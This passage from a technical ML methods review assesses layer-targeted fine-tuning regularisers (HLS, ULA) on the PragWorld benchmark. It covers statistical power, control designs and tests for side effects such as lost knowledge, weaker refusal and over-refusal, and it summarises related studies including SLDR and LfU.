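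The classifiers could have affected those layers indirectly, by changing the vectors that reach them. This effect is probably small at α = 0.001, so the task loss is the more likely cause. Plain fine-tuning had already weakened Phi's harmful layers on the two kinds of alteration for which the team reports plain fine-tuning results.

A higher starting accuracy also makes a drop more likely, whatever the layers do, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer mistakes for an ablation to correct. Suppose that switching off an MLP makes 2% of a model's right answers wrong and 2% of its wrong answers right. The unmodified Phi has 2,081 right answers and 533 wrong ones, so it would lose about 42 right answers and gain 11, a net loss of 31. A model that gets 98% of the questions right would lose 51 and gain one, a net loss of 50.

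Some layers may also have been labelled harmful originally only because ablating them offset the model's preference for one answer. Across both splits, the unmodified Phi gets 86% of the "yes" questions right and 73% of the "no" questions, the opposite of its pattern on the manual split alone. Training on nearly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples should reduce this preference, and ablating those layers would then stop helping.

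Finally, training adjusts all the layers together with every MLP switched on. Later layers learn to use the output of earlier ones, so training may make the model more dependent on each layer. A general drop in performance when layers are suppressed would then be weak evidence about whether those layers had carried misleading signals.

The most informative comparison subtracts one ablation effect from another:

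(A_l − A_0) after HLS − (A_l − A_0) after plain fine-tuning

Suppose switching off Phi's layer 11 lowers the score by 2 points after plain fine-tuning. If it lowers the score by only 0.2 points after HLS, the difference is +1.8 and HLS has probably damped the layer. If it lowers the score by 4 points after HLS, the difference is −2 and the model depends on the layer more than after plain fine-tuning. With ULA, switching off a layer that has a classifier is expected to cause a larger drop than after plain fine-tuning, while switching off any other layer should cause a similar drop.

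### How small a gain PragWorld can detect

Even a table of robust accuracies for HLS and ULA might not show which is better, because the manual split has only 98 groups. Each group counts for 1.02 points, so Phi's gain of 3.06 points from plain fine-tuning amounts to only three groups.

For a model with a robust accuracy of about 50%, the standard error over 98 groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 98) = 0.051

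or 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 10 points in each direction. Comparing two models on the same groups is more precise, because the groups on which they agree cancel out. The sign test then uses only the groups that exactly one of the models gets right. This table shows the most even split of those groups that would still be significant at the 5% level.

| Groups where the models differ | Split needed | Difference in robust accuracy |
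|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8.2 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10.2 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12.2 points |

A difference of five groups or fewer cannot be significant on this test. Even a 6-to-0 result would be less convincing than it looks, because groups from the same seed conversation are not independent.

The synthetic split would give a more precise test because it has five times as many groups as the manual split. Its robust scores are all multiples of 1/494, which implies 494 groups. Vashistha and colleagues used this split for training, but a new study could keep some of its conversations for testing.

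### SLDR and the direction of a layer's effect

Refusal research has come closer to comparing layers that help with layers that hurt. In *SLDR* (Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind L2-LoRA, proposed a repair for models that become less safe because someone has mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data.

Their first step is to score every layer of the original model. They multiply all the attention and MLP weight matrices in one layer by 1 + a, and separately by 1 − a, and count how many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses each time. The signed score is

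κ_l = max over a of (refusals at 1 + a − refusals at 1 − a) / a

with a equal to 0.1 or 0.2. A positive score means that strengthening the layer increases refusal, and a negative score means that it reduces refusal.

Suppose the model refuses 140 requests when a layer is scaled by 1.1 and 120 when it is scaled by 0.9. Dividing the difference of 20 by 0.1 gives +200. If the model refuses 152 requests at 1.2 and 118 at 0.8, dividing the difference of 34 by 0.2 gives +170. The layer's score is the larger value, +200.

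Like the scaling test behind SPPFT, this test scales a layer both above and below its normal strength. An MLP multiplies the results of three matrices together, so scaling each matrix by 1.1 can raise the MLP's output by as much as a third (1.1³ = 1.33) where the gate is fully open.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the five layers with the largest effects were 13 (+200), 12 (−185), 10 (+180), 8 (−170) and 15 (+135). Neighbouring layers 12 and 13 have nearly equal and opposite effects. A method that treats a continuous range as "safety layers", as SPPFT does, would group such layers together. The pattern fits the finding by Patrawala and colleagues that neighbouring layers in Llama 3 models partly cancel each other's effects.

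The score has two weaknesses. Taking the maximum works well for positive layers but understates negative ones. A layer with values of −200 and −185 scores −185, and one with values of −200 and +10 scores +10. Choosing the value furthest from zero would avoid this. The counts also rely on keywords, so even a helpful answer counts as a refusal if it contains "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to".

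Other ways of ranking layers by their importance for safety give quite different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues' ten highest-ranked layers included four of the top ten from each of two other rankings and two of the top ten from a third. Two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three on average. The methods measure different things, so they needn't agree, but a layer's importance depends on the test used to measure it.

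### Retraining one end or both

SLDR repairs the most positive and the most negative layer after the user's fine-tuning. It adds LoRA matrices to the attention part of these two layers and trains the matrices on 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. When the repaired model is in use, a router compares each new prompt's internal vector at the most positive layer with those of harmful and harmless examples. The router applies the repair only if the prompt is closer to the harmful examples.

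In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the data. A separate safety model rated an average of 11.54% of its responses to harmful prompts as unsafe. SLDR lowered this to 0.08%, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 92.39% to 92.32%.

The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about the choice of layers. Film reviews normally bypass the repair, so the same fine-tuned model answers them as before, and almost any choice of layers would preserve accuracy if the router worked. At four of the five shares of harmful data, accuracy was identical with and without SLDR. With no harmful data, the difference was three reviews out of 872.

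Retraining two layers can considerably reduce accuracy on a task when the repair is active for every prompt. In a version with 1,500 training examples, accuracy on film reviews was 91.40%, compared with 93.00% with the router. On sorting news stories by topic, it was 72.70%, compared with 84.30%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the router perfectly separated harmful requests from news stories, but these are easy to tell apart. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a much harder test.

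The router and the repair also work poorly on disguised requests. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful prompts into Zulu, the share of unsafe responses fell only from 66.82% to 61.53%. On plainly worded prompts, SLDR cut unsafe responses from 36.7% to 0.2% even when all the fine-tuning data were harmful, a setting in which freezing layers during training had failed badly. Because the repair is applied after fine-tuning, the harmful examples can't train the model to work around it.

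One experiment directly compared different choices of layers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses and the accuracy on film reviews after fine-tuning with 10% harmful data.

| Layers retrained | Qwen2.5-7B unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B unsafe | Mistral-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 94.61 | 49.4 | 95.18 |
| Most negative | 0.8 | 94.95 | 0.0 | 94.84 |
| Most positive | 0.2 | 94.72 | 0.2 | 94.95 |
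| Both | 0.2 | 94.61 | 0.1 | 95.07 |
| Other layers | 0.9 | 94.61 | 0.2 | 94.95 |

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that retraining both the most positive and the most negative layer is essential. On Qwen, retraining only the most positive layer was as safe as retraining both, and on Mistral, retraining only the most negative layer was slightly safer. Even retraining only the "other layers", a control chosen to exclude both, cut Mistral's unsafe responses from 49.4% to 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how many layers this control included.

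The differences are also small in absolute terms. The scores are multiples of 0.1, consistent with 1,000 prompts, so the four choices left between zero and two unsafe responses on Mistral. The largest gap on Qwen is between nine unsafe responses and two. A sign test on that gap gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.065, depending on how many prompts got unsafe responses under both choices. This is weak evidence that the layers at the ends are a better choice for Qwen, and there is no sign of an advantage for Mistral.

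The SLDR experiment trains a helpful layer and a harmful one separately, but it doesn't compare suppression with amplification. Both layers receive the same training, which makes safe answers more probable. Nothing in the loss shrinks the harmful layer's output or strengthens the helpful one's. The experiment therefore tests where to train, but not whether damping one layer works better than improving another.

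### Seven versions of one training run

A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same examples in seven ways, changing only the regularisation term and the layers it applies to.

| Version | Layers with the extra term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | None | Shows what ordinary training achieves |
| HLS | Labelled harmful | Tests suppression |
| ULA | Labelled useful | Tests amplification |
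| HLS and ULA | Both sets | Shows whether the gains add up |
| Random suppression | As many as HLS, at similar depths | Tests the harmful labels |
| Random amplification | As many as ULA, at similar depths | Tests the useful labels |
| General suppression | All | Tests whether damping has to be selective |

There have to be as many random layers as labelled ones. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to produce less toxic text by updating different groups of layers. Groups of one or two layers mostly had little effect, while groups of three or more worked better on average. Groups of the same size also gave very different results, so a single random group could make HLS look good or bad by chance. Drawing a new group for each random seed would solve this.

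Randomly chosen layers should match the depth of the selected ones, because depth determines how much of the network the extra gradient reaches. A classifier placed at random on layer 25 of Phi would train 26 layers, whereas ULA's classifiers train only the first ten. Random suppression on Phi should similarly include a layer near the top, since HLS penalises the last layer.

General suppression needs a larger β for a fair comparison. The suppression loss is an average over layers, so applying it to all 32 of Phi's layers instead of five makes the penalty on each layer 6.4 times weaker. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.0064 restores the original strength per layer.

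Researchers should then tune the strength of both methods equally. If they try four values of β but only 0.001 for α, the comparison will probably favour HLS for that reason alone. Trying four values of each on separate validation conversations would be fairer. The combined version can reuse the best α and β from the single methods, with a few extra runs to check that they work together.

The plain LoRA model with its "yes" and "no" scores recentred on the validation set would be another useful baseline, and it needs no extra training. Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would also help show whether a layer term does more than correct a preference for one answer.

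Another option without training is to switch off the chosen parts permanently. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) is a good example of how to test this, because it measures the gains on held-out questions. Its search first ranks individual attention heads, then tries small combinations of the most promising ones. In SmolLM3, removing the selected heads raised accuracy on arithmetic from 70.40% to 83.50%. The gains on three other tasks, covering reading, common sense and programming, were between 1.3 and 2.4 points. These results come from selected pairs of models and tasks, so they don't predict the gain on PragWorld, but they show that removal alone can be a strong alternative to training with a penalty.

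### How many questions and seeds

The number of test groups needed depends on the true difference in robust accuracy between two methods, δ, and on the share of groups where exactly one of them succeeds, d. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Suppose two fine-tuned models differ on 20% of the groups. This is an assumption, and a pilot run would give a better value.

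| True difference | Groups needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,744 |
| 5 points | 628 |
| 10 points | 157 |

With PragWorld's 98 manual groups, the difference would have to be about 13 points. Few people would expect a layer penalty to add that much to plain fine-tuning.

Combining the two splits gives 592 groups, enough to detect a difference of a little over five points. To use all of them, researchers could divide the conversations into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. They would have to keep each seed's conversations in one part and rerun the ablation test on the four training parts each time.

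This design mixes synthetic conversations with the more varied manual split, which makes the test easier than the original experiment. That experiment measured how well training on synthetic conversations transferred to the manual split. The trial should therefore report the 98 manual groups separately, even though they are too few for a firm conclusion. Writing several hundred new manual groups would be better if the budget allowed it.

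The calculation is also somewhat optimistic because it treats the groups as independent. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic conversations from 104 seeds, with nearly five groups per seed. If results within a seed had a correlation of 0.2, the 494 synthetic groups would contain as much information as about 280 independent ones. Resampling whole seeds when calculating the confidence interval would account for this correlation.

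Repeating runs with different random seeds addresses a different source of error, because the same method can produce different models. The classifiers in ULA start from random weights, as does one of the two LoRA matrices, and the order of the examples varies. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their main test of SLDR with four seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.33 points. Robust accuracy will probably vary more, because one changed answer can change the result for a whole group.

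If the standard deviation were 3 points and each method had five seeds, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be

3 × √(2/5) = 1.9 points

Using the same five seeds for every method could reduce this further, since paired runs would start from the same LoRA weights and process the examples in the same order. But extra seeds can't make up for a small test set, because every run would still be evaluated on the same questions.

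Testing seven versions with five seeds and five data splits takes 175 training runs per model, plus the runs for choosing α and β, though each run is short. A smaller trial could drop the combined version and general suppression, but it should keep the random controls.

It should also name its two main comparisons in advance: HLS against random suppression, and ULA against random amplification. Testing each at the 2.5% level keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less. The stricter threshold raises the number of groups needed to detect a five-point difference from 628 to about 760.

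### Which result would favour which method

The case for HLS would be strong if it beat both plain LoRA and random suppression, because that would mean the ablation test finds layers worth damping. If random suppression did as well as HLS and both beat plain LoRA, the penalty would be working as a general regulariser, and nobody would need to label the layers first. Success with general suppression would support the same conclusion.

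Likewise, a gain for ULA over random amplification would show that the labelled useful layers are good places for extra supervision. If classifiers on random layers helped just as much, the benefit would come from deep supervision in general. A gain should also come with clearer answers in the useful layers, as measured by new classifiers trained after the main run. Otherwise, the improvement probably has another cause.

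If combining ULA and HLS worked better than either method alone, the two would be correcting at least partly different mistakes. A result no better than the stronger method's would suggest that they overlap or interfere. Interference is plausible in Qwen because the gradient from ULA's classifier on layer 13 passes through layer 5, whose output HLS is meant to shrink.

Breaking the results down by type of alteration would give a more specific test. If HLS works for the stated reason, its advantage over plain LoRA should be larger for changed logical connectives, where Phi's harmful layers had the most effect, than for swapped variables, where they had the least. An equal gain on both would fit a general regularising effect better.

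Another informative experiment would reverse the labels, penalising the useful layers and attaching classifiers to the harmful ones. If the labels still hold during training, suppressing useful layers should lower accuracy. If it helped as much as HLS, that would be stronger evidence against the labels than a similar result with random layers.

When two methods show no significant difference, they may be equally good, or the trial may be too small to detect a difference. Researchers can call them equivalent only if the confidence interval excludes any difference large enough to matter, such as five points. If either HLS or ULA is equivalent to plain LoRA, plain LoRA is preferable because it needs no ablation test and no extra settings. If HLS and ULA are equivalent to each other, the choice between them would depend on how much compute each needs and on its other effects on the model (see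 "Checking for damage to other abilities").

At the published settings, ULA will probably be hard to distinguish from plain LoRA because it affects the model so weakly. HLS may or may not be distinguishable, depending on whether the code penalises the mean squared activation or the full squared norm. The easiest first step is to train plain LoRA, HLS and ULA with five seeds each on the existing data. These 15 runs per model would show how much robust accuracy varies between seeds and on how many groups the methods differ, both of which are needed to plan the full trial.

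## Checking for damage to other abilities

Vashistha and colleagues don't report testing general ability for either HLS or ULA, so the evidence about side effects is indirect. It comes mainly from experiments that remove layers or neurons, and from tests of other regularisers. The results for L2-LoRA and SLDR add little evidence, because the L2-LoRA test used a model that scored close to chance on MMLU, and the SLDR accuracy figures come from tasks the models had just learned.

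A single overall score can hide a loss on one type of question. After plain fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini answered 18 more "no" questions correctly in entity tracking but 14 fewer "yes" questions (129 out of 182, down from 143), so its overall score rose slightly.

### What each method is likely to damage

HLS removes whatever a penalised layer does that isn't needed for PragWorld, because the task loss protects only what helps the model choose between "yes" and "no" at a single token. MLPs often retrieve stored facts, so factual recall is clearly at risk. In Phi-3.5-mini, HLS also penalises the last layer, whose output goes almost directly into the scores of every possible next token, so damage there could affect anything the model writes. Penalising layers 11 and 13 also risks weakening refusal, which depends on those layers in the closely related Phi-3-mini.

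ULA changes representations that all tasks share, even though it removes nothing. Its classifiers reward the model only for separating "yes" from "no". Suppose two questions both have the answer "no", one because Noah left no oranges and the other because the speaker isn't sure where they are. The classifier loss doesn't reward keeping the vectors for these two questions apart, but a good summary of the conversations depends on the difference. The extra gradient acts on the earlier layers, whose output all the later layers use. The effect is probably small at the published α but would grow at higher values.

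Both methods also carry the risks of plain fine-tuning. After three passes through a dataset of one-word answers, a model may start giving one-word answers to everything.

### Layers that matter for one ability and not another

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time and measured how far the scores fell. Their most useful experiment kept the questions the same and changed only the scoring. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU in three ways:

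1. Compare the probabilities of the answer options.
2. Measure how probable each answer is as a continuation of the text.
3. Let the model write until it reaches a final answer.

With the first two methods, the damage was concentrated in the earliest layers. With the third, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. A layer can therefore look dispensable because the test doesn't require the model to write anything. PragWorld's layer labels come from comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so they can miss layers that the model needs for writing text.

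Song and colleagues then compared different tasks. The results in the table are for Llama-3.1-8B, except for GSM8K, where they are for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Scoring | Where removal did most harm | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value stored under a key | Probabilities | First few layers | About 80 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | Probabilities | Early layers | About 30 |
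| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | Probabilities | Early and middle layers | About 6 |
| GSM8K | Written answers | Certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because they scored the knowledge and retrieval tasks by probabilities and GSM8K by written answers. Their MMLU experiment shows that the scoring method alone can change which layers seem important. MathQA also requires reasoning, but when scored by probabilities, it depended only modestly on the middle layers. The differences between layers may reflect the form of the answer as much as the ability being tested.

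Which layers matter also varies between models. Some middle layers mattered for finding stored values in the older LLaMA-1 7B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. TALE's gains likewise depended on the task, since a layer deletion that helped with maths could ruin common-sense answers.

Removing a single attention head from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, cut the GSM8K score by as much as 60 points. A yes/no test labelled the last layer of Phi-3.5-mini harmful, but nobody has measured what that layer contributes to a written solution, so suppressing it with HLS could damage the model's performance on tasks like GSM8K.

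### Why yes/no scores can hide damage to free text

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, investigated why models with missing layers often do well on multiple-choice tests but fail when they have to write. They removed either eight attention parts or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining. The first three tests in the table have fixed answer options, and the other three require the model to write. Scores are percentages.

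| | Full model | Eight attention parts removed | Eight MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 85.9 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Winogrande | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Removing the MLPs lowered the average over five fixed-option tests from 69.3 to 64.3, and the average over five writing tests from 22.3 to 0.8. Removing attention raised the fixed-option average slightly, to 69.8, but lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points. The fixed-option tests alone would have made this removal look harmless.

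He and colleagues trace the difference to two causes. The first is the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities based on the gaps between them, so a modest change can reorder the most likely tokens. Suppose a model is about to begin an answer, and the logits are 10 for "The", 9 for "To", 3 for "yes" and 2 for "no". Damage to a layer changes the first two to 9 and 10. The four logits still point in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.995), but the probability of "The" falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so the model will probably begin its answer differently. A yes/no test compares only the logits for "yes" and "no", so its result doesn't change. In the multiple-choice prompts that He and colleagues examined, the answer options were mostly outside the most likely tokens, where the probabilities shifted much less.

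They also derive an approximation for small changes:

KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

KL divergence measures how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. Δz is the change in each token's logit, and the variance weights each token by its original probability. T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is and is usually 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence is 0.02. Tripling the standard deviation to 0.6 raises the divergence ninefold, to 0.18.

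The second cause is that a model generates each new token from the ones it has already written. If every token had an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, a one-token answer would be free of them 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer only 13% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, because one wrong token makes later ones more likely. When He and colleagues removed eight attention parts from Qwen2.5-7B, its output was closest to the full model's at the first token and then drifted further away.

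Qwen2.5-7B still solved a simple word problem after He and colleagues removed four of its MLPs, the same number that HLS penalises in this model. After they removed eight, it repeated words in a loop. One word problem is weak evidence that other abilities survived. The result also may not apply to HLS, because He and colleagues removed the MLPs that looked least important, while HLS selects layers by their effect on yes/no accuracy.

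HLS should still do less damage than outright removal, because it shrinks outputs gradually while the other weights adjust. But this adjustment may not help free text, because each PragWorld example trains the model on a one-word answer, which gives it little opportunity to repair its longer writing.

### When knowledge falls and instruction following rises

Weakening MLPs can also improve one ability while harming another. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, kept every layer of two small Llama models but removed some of the neurons in each MLP. In this kind of MLP, a neuron consists of one row of W_gate, the matching row of W_up and one column of W_down. Martra calculated the gap between the largest and smallest weight in each neuron's two rows, added the two gaps to get a score, and removed the neurons with the lowest scores.

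The table shows scores in per cent before and after pruning, with IFEval as the test of instruction following.

| | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 40% of neurons removed | 31.1 → 26.9 | 6.6 → 2.1 | 10.4 → 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% removed | 56.1 → 43.3 | 26.8 → 14.2 | 9.4 → 13.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 40% removed | 45.6 → 26.1 | 33.9 → 1.7 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

The first two are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They lost knowledge and mathematical ability but improved on IFEval. Martra suggests that pruning may remove misleading patterns from pre-training. The evidence is limited, because both models started near 10% on IFEval and gained only 26 and 20 successes out of 541 prompts. A damaged model can also satisfy some instructions by accident, such as avoiding commas. Reading the answers would show whether the models really followed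 instructions better.

The instruction-trained model lost more than half of its IFEval score, falling to the level of the pruned base model. Martra concludes that pruning removed what instruction training had added. This is only one model, but it is the most relevant of the three because the versions of Phi and Qwen in PragWorld are also instruction-trained.

The damage depended heavily on how Martra chose which neurons to remove. With 10% of neurons removed from Llama-3.2-1B, the chosen rule raised perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word from 5.4 to 17.9. Three other rules based on the weights raised it to between 407 and 1,523. The split between knowledge and instruction following may therefore result from this one rule, and it does not show which abilities HLS would preserve.

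In Martra's results, Llama-3.2-1B's MC2 score on TruthfulQA rose from 37.7% to 46.6% with 60% of the neurons removed, apparently because the model got worse. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and MC2 is the share of probability that a model gives to the true options. Suppose a question has two true and two false options, and the model gives 0.1 to each true one and 0.4 to each false one. Its score is 0.2. If damage flattens the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score doubles to 0.4, although the model still gives each false option more probability. MC1, which requires the model to rank the single correct answer first, barely changed, from 23.4% to 23.8%.

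### A regulariser tested on eleven benchmarks

The closest evidence on regularisation during fine-tuning comes from Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*. Their method, LfU, trains a model so that a small harmful change to its weights would barely alter its internal vectors. For each batch of examples, it works as follows:

1. Attach some extra weights to the current model, either LoRA matrices or one added vector per layer.
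2. Move the extra weights one small step in the direction that increases the task loss.
3. Run the examples through the model with and without the extra weights.
4. Penalise the difference between the two sets of internal vectors.

The loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖h − h′‖²

where h is a layer's vector without the extra weights, h′ is the vector with them, and the average covers all layers and tokens. If h is (1.0, 0.5) and the harmful step changes it to (0.8, 0.9), the squared difference is 0.20. With λ = 5, that adds 1.0 to the loss. A holding penalty compares the model with its original state, whereas LfU compares it with a slightly damaged version of its current state. The model can therefore move a long way from where it started. LfU also treats all layers alike and needs no labels.

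Nam and colleagues used 11 benchmarks to test for side effects, in four groups: maths, knowledge, reasoning, and "helpfulness", which covers recognising hateful text and avoiding common falsehoods. They also tried a simpler penalty on the length of the vectors after every layer, which is the tested method most similar to HLS. The table shows the average scores of Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, after training on GSM8K.

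| | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 37.9 | 72.9 | 66.1 | 44.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.5 | 73.3 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| LfU | 54.2 | 73.5 | 65.6 | 45.7 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.01 | 53.6 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 43.3 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.05 | 53.1 | 72.2 | 64.7 | 42.1 |
| Length penalty, weight 0.1 | 51.6 | 70.1 | 62.1 | 40.9 |

At a weight of 0.1, the length penalty matched plain fine-tuning on maths but lowered scores in each of the other groups by about three points. Testing only the trained skill would have missed this. The losses grow steadily with the weight, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.01 the penalty did almost no harm, so a mild version of HLS may be safe too. However, the two methods' weights aren't directly comparable, because HLS squares the length and covers only the MLP outputs of a few layers.

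LfU's own advantage is less certain. With λ at 0.1 or 1, its maths average was 48.1, more than three points below plain fine-tuning. Such a weak penalty should give nearly the same result as no penalty, so differences of about three points in maths may be noise, including LfU's 2.7-point gain at λ = 5.

When Nam and colleagues trained the same model on the ARC-Challenge science questions, the maths average hid a much larger loss on one test. With LfU, the average was 37.9 both before and after training, but GSM8K fell from 26.7 to 11.7 while ASDiv, a set of easier word problems, rose from 47.5 to 61.0. Plain fine-tuning lowered GSM8K to 10.6, so LfU prevented almost none of the loss on that test.

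LfU helped more when the training data were general instructions. On LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, plain fine-tuning lowered the maths average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.5 to 52.4, while LfU lowered it to 55.1, preventing about a third of the drop. On another instruction dataset, LfU prevented nearly all of the drop, with a final score of 60.3 against 56.6 for plain fine-tuning. Each LfU training step took three times as long as in plain fine-tuning, or 1.7 times as long in the version with added vectors.

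Nam and colleagues also tested refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to decline harmful requests, then trained it for five steps on harmful answers. The share of 330 harmful instructions that the model complied with rose from 2.7% to 34.8% after plain fine-tuning, but only from 2.4% to 5.8% with LfU. They didn't test harmless requests, so the model may have learned to decline those as well.

### What to test

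These results suggest six tests for a model trained with HLS or ULA.

| Test | Example | Damage it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks unlike the training task | MMLU, GSM8K, finding a detail in a long document | Loss of facts and skills that PragWorld doesn't need |
| Long generation | Worked solutions, summaries of several hundred words | Mistakes that build up from token to token |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Loss of what instruction training added |
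| Refusal | Plainly harmful requests | Compliance that the original model would have avoided |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Refusals of ordinary questions |
| Confidence | Stated probabilities compared with the share of right answers | Changes that leave accuracy the same |

Researchers should report each benchmark separately, because the average in the ARC experiment hid the fall on GSM8K. They should also score MMLU twice, once from the option probabilities and once from written answers. If only the written score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but has trouble expressing it. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text is a first check that takes little compute, but it can't replace reading some long answers.

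Refusal and over-refusal should be measured together, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect refusal score. For instruction following, the answers should be read as well as scored, since a model that now gives one-word replies will still satisfy some of the instructions.

Training can raise or lower the model's confidence. Shrinking the last layer's output may flatten the probabilities, while long training on yes/no labels may push them towards 0 and 1. Suppose the original model gives 200 answers a probability of about 0.9, and 180 of them are right. If the trained model gives the same answers a probability of 0.6, its accuracy is unchanged, but anyone using the probabilities to decide which answers to check will check far too many.

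### Accepting or rejecting a run

Each test needs two baselines, the original model and plain fine-tuning. Comparing the two shows how much damage the training data did, and comparing plain fine-tuning with HLS or ULA shows the effect of the layer term. Leaving out either baseline can be misleading. In the ARC experiment, LfU's GSM8K score was one point higher than plain fine-tuning's but 15 points lower than the original model's.

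Before seeing any results, researchers should also decide how large a drop in other abilities they will accept. With six kinds of test, it is easy to find a reason afterwards to dismiss a drop on one of them. The limit depends on the model's purpose. Worse summaries are acceptable in a system that only answers yes/no questions, but not in a general assistant.

As an example, suppose the limit on GSM8K is a loss of three points compared with plain fine-tuning. The test has 1,319 questions. Only the plainly fine-tuned model gets 130 of them right, only the HLS model gets 51 right, and the two agree on the rest. The HLS model has lost 79 questions, or 6.0 points. If a and b are the two counts and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

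√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n = √(181 − 4.7) / 1,319 = 0.010

or 1.0 point. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 4.0 to 8.0 points. All of it is above the limit, so the researchers should reject the run, even if robust accuracy on PragWorld has risen by eight points and the probability-based MMLU score has hardly changed.

With counts of 58 and 51, the loss would be 0.5 points with an interval from −1.0 to 2.1, so the run would pass. With counts of 76 and 50, the loss would be 2.0 points with an interval from 0.3 to 3.6. That interval includes the limit, so the researchers would need more questions before accepting the run. They should then compare any run that passes with the original model in the same way. To make a claim about HLS in general, they would also need to test several random seeds.

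The kind of failure can help show what to change. If written answers get worse while option scores hold up, the last layer is the first to remove from Phi's penalised list. If refusal weakens, a holding penalty on layers 11 to 15 is worth trying. If scores drop on every test, β is probably too high. If plain fine-tuning fails the same tests, the layer term isn't the main cause, and mixing ordinary text into the training data is a better first step.
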